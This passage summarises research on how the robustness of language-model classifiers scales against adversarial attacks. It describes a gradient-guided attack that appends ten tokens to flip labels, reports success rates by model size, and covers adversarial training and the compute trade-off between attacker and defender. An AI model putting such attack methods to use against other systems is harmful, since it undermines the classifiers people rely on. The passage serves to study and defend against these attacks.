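Text classifiers have been scaled much further than image classifiers. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, fine-tuned pretrained language models as classifiers on 20,000 examples per task. They used the Pythia family, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. The tasks included detecting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, and deciding which of two words is longer.

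The main attack appends ten tokens (short pieces of text) to the input and uses the model's gradients to choose replacements for them, one at a time, until the label changes. Text is discrete and the adversary adds to it instead of moving it a small distance, so the $nd$ theorems don't directly apply. Even the smallest classifier has about 380 parameters per fine-tuning example, so the experiments can show what happens far beyond $p = n$, but not whether passing that point matters.

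Size alone did not reliably make models robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no visible difference. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size helped somewhat on film reviews but not on spam. The smallest and largest Pythia models both classified at least 98% of ordinary spam examples correctly, so poor accuracy on unattacked examples can't explain why size didn't help on that task.

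Adversarial training had a much larger and more consistent effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 attacks to a pool, whether or not they had succeeded, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. More rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. A classifier with 7.6 million parameters can therefore resist this attack about as well as one with 11.6 billion, if it trains for long enough.

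Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still used more compute, because each round required more. Models that started with an advantage kept it, but adversarial training didn't widen the gap. As in the scaling laws for CIFAR-10, size and data partly substitute for each other, and the largest model doesn't always reach a given level of robustness with the least compute.

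Size helped more clearly when the attack changed after training. Howe and colleagues moved the added tokens from the end of the text to 90% of the way through. Larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly with further training or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start of the text, robustness did not transfer reliably at any model size.

Howe and colleagues also found that at every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, the attacker could restore the old success rate by less than doubling the compute for the attack. But larger models took more compute to attack at a given level of defence, and they think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues.
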